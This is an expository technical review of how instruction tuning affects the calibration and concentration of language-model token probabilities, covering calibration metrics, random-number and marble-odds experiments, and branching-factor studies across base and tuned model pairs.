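# Calibration and concentration of token probabilities in base and instruction-tuned language models

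## Token probabilities and how their calibration is measured

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it uses those probabilities to pick the next token. Many people also read the probability of an answer as the model's confidence that the answer is right, and rely on it to decide which answers to accept and which to send to a person for checking.

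That use makes sense only if the probabilities track how often answers are correct, and training can weaken this link. In open-weight families (those whose parameters anyone can download) such as Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3, both from 2024, training a model to follow instructions pushes its probabilities towards 0 and 1, usually with little change in how many answers are right. Researchers disagree about whether the probabilities still carry information about uncertainty after this training. Part of the disagreement is about measurement, because a model can score perfectly on the most popular measure of calibration even if its confidence scores don't help a user distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

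### From logits to probabilities

The last layer of the network produces one real number for each token in the vocabulary, the token's logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. With $K$ candidate tokens and logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the probability of token $k$ is

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The temperature $T$ is 1 by default. As Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) describe in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, a temperature above 1 flattens the distribution, and every option approaches $1/K$ as $T$ grows without limit. As $T$ falls towards 0, the probability of the option with the largest logit approaches 1. For example, four candidates with logits 3, 1, 0 and 0 receive probabilities of 0.81, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.04 at $T=1$. The leading candidate drops to 0.55 at $T=2$ and rises to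 0.98 at $T=0.5$. The candidates stay in the same order throughout, so the top answer and the accuracy do not change.

Token probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits. The odds of one token against another are $\exp((z_i - z_j)/T)$, so at $T=1$ a gap of 2 gives odds of about 7 to 1 and a gap of 5 gives about 148 to 1. If further training stretched every gap by the same factor, the new model would give the same probabilities as the old model at a lower temperature. This is why researchers try to correct miscalibration with temperature scaling, which fits $T$ on questions with known answers.

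An answer that runs over several tokens needs one more step. The probability of the whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Multiplying token probabilities penalizes long answers, since even twenty tokens at 0.95 each give a product of 0.36. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, describe the usual correction, which takes the $n$-th root of the product for an answer of $n$ tokens. They also distinguish token probabilities from stated confidence, where the model writes out how sure it is. Researchers have to prompt the model for stated confidence, but it computes token probabilities anyway.

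### Base models, tuned models and chat templates

Developers build a language model in two phases. In the first, pretraining, they train the network to predict the next token in a very large body of ordinary text. A base model has had only this training. Given a question, it continues with whatever tends to follow in such text, which may be an answer or another question. Pretraining minimises the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Guo and colleagues note the standard result that the expected loss is lowest only when the predicted distribution equals the true one. Pretraining therefore penalises overconfidence. If a text can continue in two ways and the first occurs 70% of the time, a model that gives the first a probability of 0.70 has an average loss of 0.61, while one that gives it 0.99 has an average loss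 of 1.39.

Post-training is all training after pretraining, and it produces an instruction-tuned model, or tuned model for short. It commonly starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model on example requests paired with good responses. The loss is still cross-entropy, but the text is narrower and much more uniform than the pretraining text.

Preference optimisation usually follows, using judgements about which of two responses is better as the training signal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to these judgements and then train the language model to produce responses that earn high reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Neither method trains the model to match the frequencies of any text. *Trained on Tokens,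 Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), a theoretical and experimental paper, predicts calibration, under certain conditions, for models trained with cross-entropy, the loss used in pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. Its theory gives no reason to expect calibration after RLHF, DPO or reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers, but does not rule it out.

Post-training does not necessarily add much knowledge. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared the base model with the RLHF model on multiple-choice exam questions and found that they did equally well on average. A difference in confidence between a base model and its post-trained version therefore does not simply reflect a difference in knowledge.

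Tuned models also come with a chat template, a set of markers that divides a prompt into the user's turns and the assistant's. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, present the same question with and without the template. Without the template, the prompt is a plain document with the question and its options, ending in "Answer:". With the template, the question is in the user's turn and the assistant's turn already begins with "Answer:". Tuned models can also be given the plain document, so an experimenter can vary the training and the format separately.

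### Reading confidence from A, B, C and D

Most calibration studies of token probabilities use multiple-choice questions because one token can then stand for a whole answer. The questions very often come from MMLU, a test that covers 57 subjects with four options per question. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, label the options with letters and look at the probability of each letter as the next token. They explain that the model has to see the options first because a free answer can be worded in many ways. "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" name the same man, but they are different strings and would split the probability between them. Low probability on one string would then reflect the variety of possible wordings as much as doubt about the answer.

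The four answer letters never receive all of the probability, because the model also assigns some to other continuations, such as a line break or the word "The". Researchers usually divide each letter's probability by the sum of the four. If a base model gives A, B, C and D the probabilities 0.12, 0.06, 0.04 and 0.02, the sum is 0.24 and the rescaled values are 0.50, 0.25, 0.17 and 0.08. The model's answer is A and its confidence is 0.50.

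*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) measured how much probability models from several families put on the four answer letters of a multiple-choice question. With the prompt the paper finally adopted, which opens with detailed instructions, the average total was 0.24 for base models and 0.99 for tuned models. Unless the letter probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, a base model would look underconfident merely because it often failed to answer with a letter, and the paper found unscaled probabilities misleading for this reason. With a simpler prompt that had no instructions and ended in "The correct answer is", the averages were 0.59 for base models and 0.36 for tuned ones. No single wording suits both kinds of model, which makes them difficult to compare.

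Other details of the prompt also affect measured calibration. Kadavath and colleagues found that their base models became better calibrated when the prompt contained five worked examples, and worse when "none of the above" replaced one of the options. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) examines writing the opening words of the response in advance, so that the answer letter is the natural next token. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, this reduced the calibration error from 0.206 to 0.129, measured with a variant of the score defined below. A measured calibration error therefore applies to a model used with a particular prompt.

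### Calibration and its scores

A model is calibrated if its confidence agrees with its accuracy at every level of confidence. Guo and colleagues state the condition as

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1]$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the model's answer, $Y$ the right answer and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. Of 100 answers given with confidence 0.8, 80 should be right. The condition concerns groups of answers; no single answer can be calibrated or miscalibrated. It is also separate from accuracy, because a model that is right half the time satisfies it by giving 0.5 to everything.

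In a finite set of questions, hardly any two answers have the same confidence score, so researchers group answers into bins of similar confidence. A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it mean that confidence exceeds accuracy. The plain diagram does not show how many answers each bin holds, which is a serious omission when nearly all of them fall in one bin, so Müller and colleagues shade their bins by count.

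The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. It takes the gap between accuracy and confidence in each bin and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, $M$ the number of bins and $N$ the number of answers. For example, Guo and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.165 for a 110-layer network and 0.049 for a much older, less accurate five-layer network on a standard image-classification test with 100 categories.

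The choice of bins can change the result considerably. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, gives a toy example of nine images with confidences between 0.51 and 0.92, six of them classified correctly. Five equal bins give an ECE of 0.104. Ten bins give about 0.18, or 0.24 if a score of exactly 0.70 goes into the bin above that boundary instead of the bin below. The effect is smaller with thousands of questions, but it does not disappear. Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026), in *Beyond ECE*, object that ECE counts a gap between confidence and accuracy equally wherever it occurs. A confidence of 0.55 with an accuracy of 0.50 counts as much as a confidence of 0.99 with an accuracy of 0.94, although in the second case errors are six times as frequent as the confidence implies.

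The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $\hat{p}_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat{p}_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that reporting the true probabilities gives the best expected score. It combines calibration with discrimination, which is how reliably right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones.

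AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not change if every confidence rises but the order stays the same.

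### Three models with the same accuracy

Suppose three models answer the same 100 questions and each gets 70 right. Model 1 gives confidence 0.9 on 50 questions and gets 45 of them right. It gives 0.5 on the other 50 and gets 25 right. Model 2 gives 0.99 on every question. Model 3 gives 0.70 on every question.

| | Confidence scores | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.9 on 50 questions, 0.5 on 50 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
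| Model 2 | 0.99 on all | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Model 3 | 0.70 on all | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |

A user of Model 1 can accept the answers scored 0.9, check the rest, and expect 10% of the accepted answers to be wrong. Model 3 also has a perfect ECE, but it scores every answer at its overall accuracy, so no threshold separates safer answers from riskier ones. Model 2 has the same problem, and its uniform score of 0.99 also overstates its accuracy. Lowering that score to 0.70 would remove all the calibration error but make Model 2 equivalent to Model 3.

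The Brier score does distinguish the three models. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026), a study of police crash reports, refers to a decomposition that explains how. The score equals uncertainty plus miscalibration minus resolution, which is the extent to which accuracy differs between groups of answers with different confidence. Uncertainty depends only on accuracy and is $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$ for all three models. Model 3 has zero miscalibration and zero resolution, so its score is 0.21. Resolution lowers Model 1's score by 0.04, and miscalibration raises Model 2's score by $0.29^2$, or about 0.08.

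### Concentration, overconfidence and polarization

"Overconfident", "peaked" and "collapsed" describe different things, though writers on this subject often use them interchangeably. Much of the later argument depends on distinguishing them.

Concentration is a property of the single distribution that a model computes at one position in a text. It is high when a few tokens hold most of the probability. Researchers measure it by the largest probability or by the entropy, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, from which they also compute the branching factor, the effective number of possible next tokens at that position. High concentration is not in itself a fault, since nearly all the probability after "The capital of France is" should be on one token.

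Overconfidence is mean confidence minus accuracy over many questions. It is 0.29 for Model 2 and zero for the other two. A single distribution is not enough to establish it, because it depends on how often the answers are right. ECE doesn't measure it directly either, because ECE ignores whether confidence is above or below accuracy. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) warns that a nonzero ECE can mix overconfidence with underconfidence. If a model gave 0.9 confidence to half its answers and 0.5 to the other half, and 70% were right in both halves, its ECE would be 0.20 and its average overconfidence would be zero.

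Confidence scores are polarized when, across a set of questions, they cluster at the extremes and hardly distinguish one question from another. The degree of polarization varies between models. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) reports that on MMLU, GPT-4o Mini returned a confidence of exactly 1.0 on 45.7% of questions and GPT-4o on 22.7%, compared with 0.1% for Llama 3.1 405B.

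Müller and colleagues stress that polarization is different from overconfidence, and they show how ECE can hide polarization. ECE is low when all the scores fall in a narrow range near the model's accuracy, which will often happen on easy tests. A model that gives 0.99 to every answer on a test where it gets 97% right has an ECE of 0.02, and a reader who saw only that figure would think its confidence scores were excellent. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) notes the same weakness of ECE at high accuracy.

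The shape of the histogram does not establish Müller and colleagues' further claim that a polarized model has lost all discriminative signal. If Model 2 instead gave 0.999 on the 50 questions where Model 1 gave 0.9, and 0.981 on the others, its mean would still be 0.99 and its ECE 0.29, and a ten-bin chart would look the same. Yet its AUROC would rise from 0.50 to 0.74, matching Model 1's, because both models' scores would now be in the same order. Whether tuned models resemble the original Model 2 or this altered version is an empirical question that neither ECE nor a coarse histogram can answer.

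### Why calibration figures from different papers do not compare

Studies that report "ECE on MMLU" have often computed different quantities, mainly because they include different probabilities in the sum. In the top-answer version, which *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) describes as perhaps the most common, each question contributes one score, the model's confidence in the answer it chose. Kadavath and colleagues compute their ECE this way, although their calibration charts include the probabilities of all the options. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense use all four options in the ECE itself, so each question contributes four scores, one of which belongs to the right answer.

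Scoring every option instead of only the top answer can halve a model's measured calibration error. Suppose each of Model 2's 100 questions has four options, and the 0.01 that remains after the top answer is split equally among the other three. Its ECE over the top answers is 0.29. Scoring every option gives 400 scores. One hundred of them are 0.99 and are for the right answer 70% of the time, a gap of 0.29. The other 300 are about 0.003 and are for the right answer 10% of the time, a gap of about 0.097. The weighted average of the two gaps is an ECE of 0.145. The Brier score also falls by about half, from 0.29 to 0.15.

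Studies also bin predictions differently. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used 10 of equal width, and Kadavath and colleagues used 10 with an equal number of predictions in each. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions* reports adaptive calibration error, which also adjusts its bins to the data. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked developers' public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Llama 3 and Qwen3, and found no calibration figures in any of them.

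An expected calibration error of 0.10 in one paper and 0.20 in another may differ only because the papers calculated it differently. The most reliable evidence on how tuning affects calibration therefore comes from papers that measured a base model and its tuned version with the same procedure.

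## How far instruction tuning narrows the distribution

The clearest comparisons of base and tuned models use tasks where no single answer is right. If tuning makes a model more confident about the capital of Australia, the model may only have become better at replying with the name of a city. A request for a random number between 1 and 30 rules out that explanation, because every number should have a probability of 1/30 and any further concentration is an error. Tasks like this therefore measure concentration rather than overconfidence.

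### Asking for a random number

Most researchers who have studied this request sent it to a model many times and counted the replies, often about 100 for each setting. So few replies cannot show how the probability of 17 compares with that of 18, and the counts also reflect whatever the sampling software did to the model's probabilities. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, computed the probabilities directly, for open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters. The prompt asked for a random integer between 1 and $N$ and told the model to reply with only the number. The probability of each integer $n$ is

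$$P(n) = \sum_{v \in \mathcal{T}(n)} \Bigl[\prod_i P(v_i \mid x, v_{<i})\Bigr] \times P(\text{stop} \mid x, v)$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $\mathcal{T}(n)$ contains two spellings of the number, with and without a space in front, since most tokenizers treat these as different tokens. The product in brackets is the probability of writing that spelling. The final factor is the probability that the model then stops, either with an end marker or with a line break.

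The stop factor is needed because "1" is also the beginning of "17". Suppose a model writes "1" with probability 0.5. It then stops 10% of the time and continues with "7" 60% of the time, and after "17" it stops 95% of the time. The probability of the answer 1 is $0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.05$, and the probability of 17 is $0.5 \times 0.6 \times 0.95 = 0.285$. Without the stop factor, 1 would get a probability of 0.5, most of which belongs to longer numbers.

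Adding up $P(n)$ over the whole range gives the probability of a valid reply, which was 0.97 for base Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.98 for base Llama 3.1 8B. Ansari divided each $P(n)$ by this total, much as researchers rescale the probabilities of answer letters, and excluded models whose total was below 0.10, which left fifteen pairs of base and tuned models. To check the method, Ansari drew 5,000 replies from the small model Qwen3 0.6B. Its most likely number had a computed probability of 0.579 and a sampled frequency of 0.587.

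The distance from a uniform distribution is the total variation distance,

$$\mathrm{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|P(n) - \frac{1}{N}\right|$$

with $P(n)$ now rescaled to sum to 1. It is the share of the probability that would have to move to make every number equally likely. For $N = 30$ it runs from 0 to 0.967, the value for a model that always gives the same number.

Ansari used different prompts for the two kinds of model, each making a number the natural continuation. Base models received plain text with two worked examples, one asking for an integer between 1 and 7 and the other for an integer between 1 and 12, followed by the real question and "A:". Tuned models received the question in their chat template, with the reply already begun as "Answer: ". Without this opening, a tuned model may begin with a word such as "Sure", and the comparison would mix the effect of tuning with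 the effect of forcing a number at that point.

At $N = 30$, all 15 tuned models were further from uniform than their base models. The table shows seven of the pairs. The effective number of choices, calculated here from Ansari's entropy figures, is the exponential of the distribution's entropy. It is 30 for a uniform distribution and 1 for a model that always gives the same number.

| Model | TV, base | TV, tuned | Effective choices, base | Effective choices, tuned | Most likely number, base | Most likely number, tuned |
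|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.110 | 0.784 | 28.9 | 4.4 | 22 | 17 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.235 | 0.910 | 25.2 | 1.5 | 17 | 23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.107 | 0.623 | 28.8 | 6.5 | 25 | 14 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.079 | 0.561 | 29.2 | 11.1 | 12 | 14 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.063 | 0.520 | 29.1 | 13.4 | 19 | 17 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.135 | 0.966 | 28.5 | 1.0 | 5 | 17 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 0.145 | 0.260 | 28.3 | 24.4 | 17 | 17 |

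The base version of Qwen 2.5 7B is nearly as random as a fair 30-sided die, and the tuned version is about as random as a die with four or five sides. Google's Gemma 3 4B is the extreme case, assigning a probability of 0.9996 to the number 17 after tuning. SmolLM2, a small model from Hugging Face, hardly narrows at all. Some base models are already far from uniform. Qwen 2.5 1.5B, for example, had a distance from uniform of 0.498 before tuning and 0.739 after. The gap is similar at other ranges. When the range was 1 to 5, the median distance was 0.18 for base models and 0.68 for tuned ones, and when it was 1 to 100, the medians were 0.24 and 0.84.

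Because the base and tuned prompts were not identical, part of the gap could come from the format. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, used the same prompt throughout an experiment on Qwen 2.5. They calculated how tuning had changed the model's parameters and added varying amounts of that change to the base model. Their tasks had known odds, such as a fair coin or a uniform draw from 1 to 5. The average total variation distance from the correct odds rose from 0.198 with none of the change added to 0.459 with all of it and 0.519 with 125% of it. The new parameters therefore narrow the distribution even when the prompt stays the same.

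### The decoder and the favoured number

All the distances in the table come from probabilities at temperature 1 with no tokens discarded, so the narrowing exists before the decoding software acts. That software often alters the model's probabilities before it draws a token, which could make a model look more concentrated than it is. One common method, top-p or nucleus sampling, keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to $p$ and discards the rest. When Ansari applied top-p at 0.95, it added a median of 0.035 to the distance and never more than 0.082, while tuning added 0.674 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.516 for Llama 3.1 8B.

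The decoder can have a larger effect at lower temperatures. For Qwen3 0.6B at a temperature of 0.7, top-p raised the probability of the most likely number from 0.58 to 0.80 on one machine and to 0.68 on another. The two machines used different number formats, and tiny rounding differences determined which numbers top-p kept.

Tuning changed the most likely number in 12 of the 15 pairs, so it does more than sharpen the base model's existing preferences. Gemma 3 4B gave 17 slightly less than its fair share of the probability before tuning and nearly all of the probability afterwards. Qwen3 1.7B gave 17 more than five times its fair share before tuning and about a hundredth of its fair share afterwards. The probability of 17 rose in ten pairs and fell in five, so tuning does not make every model favour the same number.

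Tuned models do share some new biases. At $N = 30$, the median base model gave 10 and 20 about as much probability as a uniform distribution would, while the median tuned model gave them 6% of that. Base models returned the endpoints, 1 and 30, about a third as often as an average number between them, and tuned models almost never returned them.

Raising the temperature would restore the base distribution only if tuning acted exactly like a lower temperature. On this task at least, tuning changes the ranking of the options as well as widening the gaps between them. In Qwen3 1.7B, it cuts the probability of 17, the base model's most likely number, from 0.18 to 0.0004 and raises that of 15 to 0.99. A change of temperature can reorder numbers with similar probabilities when a number takes two tokens, but it could hardly cause a shift this large.

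### The branching factor

A random number is only one or two tokens long. To measure concentration over whole responses, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, use the branching factor, which extends the effective number of choices to a sequence. For a response $Y_{1:N}$ of $N$ tokens to a prompt $x$,

$$B(x) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\,H(Y_{1:N} \mid x)\right)$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the distribution over complete responses. If the model chose among $k$ equally likely tokens at every step, $H$ would be $N \log k$ and the branching factor would be $k$. Since it is an average, it does not show where in the response the choices occur. A two-token response with two options at each step has a branching factor of 2, and so does one with four options at the first step and only one at the second.

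An exact calculation would have to cover every possible response, so Yang and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each prompt and averaged the entropy at each step. For long responses they used the average negative log probability of the sampled tokens, which takes less computation and converges to the same value as the response gets longer. The estimates are too low because 50 samples miss many rare continuations. They also used temperature 1 and top-p 0.9, which discards the least likely tokens. Base models put more probability on those tokens, so this probably makes the gap between base and tuned models look smaller than it is. The values also depend on the tokenizer, so only models from the same family are comparable.

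Across tasks that included exam questions, news articles and stories, base models in the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families usually had two to five times the branching factor of their tuned versions. The difference was greatest at the start of a response, where a base model could have a branching factor of 12, or about a dozen plausible ways to begin, compared with 1.2 for a tuned model. Yang and colleagues also compared the effects of tuning, model size, model generation and the amount of detail in the prompt, and found that tuning accounted for roughly 80% or more of the four combined. The reduction was mildest in OLMo 2, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, and they used its intermediate checkpoints to measure the drop by training stage.

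The branching factor usually declines as a response gets longer, in both base and tuned models. This happens even when the prompt is a string of random tokens, which has no topic to make the continuation more predictable. To find out why, the researchers replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of a response with random ones and let the model continue. The branching factor jumped and then generally fell again in both kinds of model. Models therefore seem to become more predictable as they condition on their own text, even without tuning. Tuning changes the level of the branching factor and how steeply it falls at the beginning. A fair comparison has to use the same positions in both models' responses, because otherwise a model will appear more concentrated just because it writes longer answers.

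### Sensitivity to decoding settings

If a tuned model has few plausible tokens at each step, temperature and top-p should affect it less. Yang and colleagues tested this on science and mathematics questions from MMLU, prompting the model to write out its reasoning before answering. The table compares a common setting (temperature 0.6, top-p 0.9) with temperature 1 and no truncation.

| Model | Accuracy at 0.6, top-p 0.9 | Accuracy at 1.0, no truncation | Relative loss |
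|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, base | 78.0% | 63.5% | 18.6% |
| Llama 3 70B, tuned | 78.5% | 75.9% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 54.0% | 37.0% | 31.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 63.0% | 50.5% | 19.8% |

The 70B models are the most informative pair because they were almost equally accurate at the common setting. Sampling from the full distribution lowered the base model's accuracy by 14.5 percentage points and the tuned model's by 2.6. The paper concludes that tuned models typically lose less than 10%. The tuned 8B model lost less than its base version, but it still lost nearly 20%, slightly more than the 70B base model.

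The gap in branching factor was much smaller when the researchers measured it at temperature 0.6 on the same kind of question. The branching factor was 1.35 for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and 1.31 for the tuned version. For the 70B models, it was 1.31 for the base version and 1.28 for the tuned one. A low temperature also concentrates the base model's probabilities, which brings the two versions closer together. The measured narrowing therefore depends heavily on temperature, and someone who always samples at 0.6 may notice little of it.

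Small differences per token can compound over a response. Over 200 tokens, a branching factor of 1.35 gives about 400 times as many effective responses as one of 1.31, since $(1.35/1.31)^{200} \approx 400$. The tuned models were also more consistent at this temperature. With one sampled answer per question, the standard deviation of the results was 27.8 for the 70B base model and 16.4 for the tuned one.

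### When the prompt states the odds

A prompt can also specify how the probability should be divided. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) wrote prompts in which someone draws a marble from a bag of 17 red and 99 blue ones, and the next word is its color. The correct probabilities are 17/116 for "red" and 99/116 for "blue". In other problems, lightning strikes a tree in a grove of spruce and cedar, or someone draws a whole number uniformly from a short range. The paper calls a model "calibrated" if its probabilities match the stated odds, regardless of how often it answers questions correctly.

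The results for Llama 3.1 8B show why one measure is not enough. The table gives the probability the model puts on the valid options, the entropy of its distribution minus that of the correct distribution, and the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions. A negative entropy difference means the model's distribution is too concentrated, and a lower Wasserstein distance is better.

| Task | Probability on valid options, base / tuned | Entropy difference in bits, base / tuned | Distance, base / tuned |
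|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 0.38 / 0.80 | +0.08 / −0.11 | 0.55 / 0.40 |
| Word problems | 0.54 / 0.86 | −0.11 / −0.33 | 0.53 / 0.48 |
| Uniform draws | 0.82 / 0.78 | +0.34 / −0.70 | 0.17 / 0.43 |

The tuned model was closer to the right distribution on the first two tasks. But the base model put only 38% of its probability on the two colours, and Lovering and colleagues did not rescale this to 100%, so it would have scored badly however it divided that 38%. On uniform draws, both versions put about 80% of their probability on valid numbers, and the tuned model was much further from the right distribution. Its most likely number had an average probability of 0.60, compared with 0.25 for the base model and 0.23 for a perfect one. The tuned models also had an advantage because only their prompts included an instruction to match the odds in the text.

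The other seven open-weight pairs in the study narrowed too. Across all eight, the average probability of the most likely number on uniform draws rose from 0.28 to 0.66 after tuning. The most likely number was the same before and after tuning in 48% of cases, far more often than Ansari found. These ranges contained only about five numbers on average, so chance alone would produce agreement in roughly 20% of cases. Tuned models therefore keep some of their base models' preferences, and Ansari's result for the range 1 to 30 does not fully apply to shorter lists.

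Which option gets the extra probability often depends on irrelevant details. With 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones, GPT-4o gave red a probability of 99.7%, when the correct figure was 50.2%. GPT-4o mini usually chose the more numerous colour if the prompt listed white before purple, but chose purple regardless of the numbers if purple came first. On the colour problems, a rule that always gives 70% to the more numerous option was closer to the correct probabilities than any model in the study.

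Jang and colleagues found the same narrowing by sampling. They asked models to draw from five stated distributions, 200 times each, and measured the total variation distance between the answers and the stated odds. Tuning raised the average distance from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen 2.5 7B. For tuned Qwen, the distances on the five tasks were 0.80, 0.50, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.50. A model that picked one of the most likely options and repeated it every time would have exactly these distances. Llama was less consistent, and on a 70/30 choice its tuned version came closer to the stated odds than its base version, with a distance of 0.02 instead of 0.15. Both base models also did poorly on the two uneven distributions with five options.

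Raising the temperature helps little when the gaps between logits are this large. On some of the paper's tasks, the logits of GPT-4o's two leading options differed by more than 14. Turning a gap of 14 into odds of 70 to 30 would take a temperature of $14/\ln(70/30)$, or about 17, and OpenAI's interface allows at most 2. GPT-4o could still describe the right distribution when asked. Its descriptions had an average distance of 0.03 from the odds stated in the prompt, compared with 0.52 for its samples.

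Models from 2026 also do badly on such tasks. In *UnpredictaBench*, Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026) compiled 448 problems, ranging from named statistical distributions to short programs with random output, and drew 100 answers to each. A model's score is the share of problems on which a statistical test with a lenient threshold fails to distinguish its answers from real random draws. The best model, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, scored 33%. GPT-5.4 scored 15% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 5%. In two examples with Llama 3.2 1B, the samples closely followed the model's own probabilities, which is further evidence that the decoder is not the cause.

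The same paper compares three small base models with their tuned versions on the text and code problems, and only Ministral 3B seems to have scored higher after tuning, by about one percentage point. The paper's conclusion that tuning slightly improved the score in each case, while usually reducing diversity, appears to be a counterexample, but its more detailed results do not support an improvement for the other two models. Tuned Llama 3.2 1B scored 10% on code and 4% on text, while its base model scored 11% on the two together. Tuned Qwen 3.5 2B scored 14% on code and 13% on text, while its base model scored 17% on the two together. Abaskohi and colleagues do identify a benefit of tuning, which is that tuned models less often produce values that the distribution does not allow.

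*Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration* (2025), a page on the personal website of Charles Lovering, the original study's first author, follows up on the marble problems with 10,000 new examples for each of several later OpenAI models. GPT-4.1 mini almost always chose the colour that came first in the prompt, and GPT-5.2 always chose the more numerous one. OpenAI provides token probabilities for GPT-5.2 only with its reasoning turned off, so the result applies to that mode. Without a public base model, nobody outside the company can measure how much of the concentration came from tuning. Always choosing the more numerous colour is the best policy for guessing which marble someone drew, but it means that GPT-5.2 treats a bag with 99 red and 98 blue marbles much like a bag with hardly any blue ones, and a user cannot tell the two bags apart from its token probabilities.

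## The view that post-training destroys the probabilities as a measure of confidence

Results like GPT-5.2's on the marble problems have led some researchers to conclude that token probabilities are no longer usable as confidence scores after post-training. They argue that pretraining makes the probabilities meaningful because its loss is lowest when they are accurate. Post-training has a different objective, and the best way to meet it is to put all the probability on the most likely answer. The weaker version of this view is that the resulting probabilities are too high, and the stronger version is that they no longer contain the information a user would need to correct them.

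### From calibrated base models to polarized scores

In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues tested base models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters on a wide range of exam-style questions. When the prompt showed lettered options, the largest of these models came close to perfect calibration, without the adjustment that earlier studies had typically needed to make a language model's probabilities match its accuracy. This held even on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The researchers also ran a quick experiment on an RLHF version and found it badly miscalibrated. This did not surprise them, because reinforcement learning tends to collapse a model's predictions towards whatever earns the most reward. A single temperature change largely fixed the problem, which supports the rival view that the probabilities remain informative after post-training.

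A year later, OpenAI published calibration plots of GPT-4 before and after post-training, on the same subset of MMLU. The base model's points lay almost exactly on the diagonal, with an ECE of 0.007. After post-training, the ECE was 0.074. The plots include all four answer options, which tends to lower the measured error. The comparison is strong because the two versions did about equally well on exams, and it became the standard citation for the claim that post-training harms calibration. But OpenAI did not show how the confidence scores were distributed, so we can't tell whether they had all risen somewhat or had clustered near 1.

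High confidence on exam questions may also be justified, since a model that knows the answer should be nearly certain. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, ruled out this explanation by asking questions whose answers are uncertain even given the prompt. They gave each model ten facts about a respondent to a US census survey, such as age and sex, and asked whether the person earned more or less than $50,000 a year. People who share all ten facts have different incomes, so even a perfect predictor would often give an intermediate probability. The score was the rescaled probability of one answer letter, averaged over the two orders of the options.

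On 160,000 respondents, the base version of Llama 3 70B was right 70% of the time and the tuned version 69%. Overconfidence went from −0.07 to +0.22, which implies that mean confidence rose from about 0.63 to about 0.91. The ECE rose from 0.20 to 0.27, and six of the study's eight pairs of base and tuned models showed an increase. The base models' scores clustered around 0.5, while the tuned models' scores were often near 0 or 1.

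Cruz and colleagues then varied how much information about each person the prompt included. They started with only place of birth and race, which are weak predictors of income, and added two facts at a time. The standard deviation of the scores stayed between 0.02 and 0.06 for the base version of Mixtral 8x7B, but was much higher for the tuned version, between 0.16 and 0.41. The tuned model did become less confident when it had fewer facts, so its scores did respond somewhat to the evidence.

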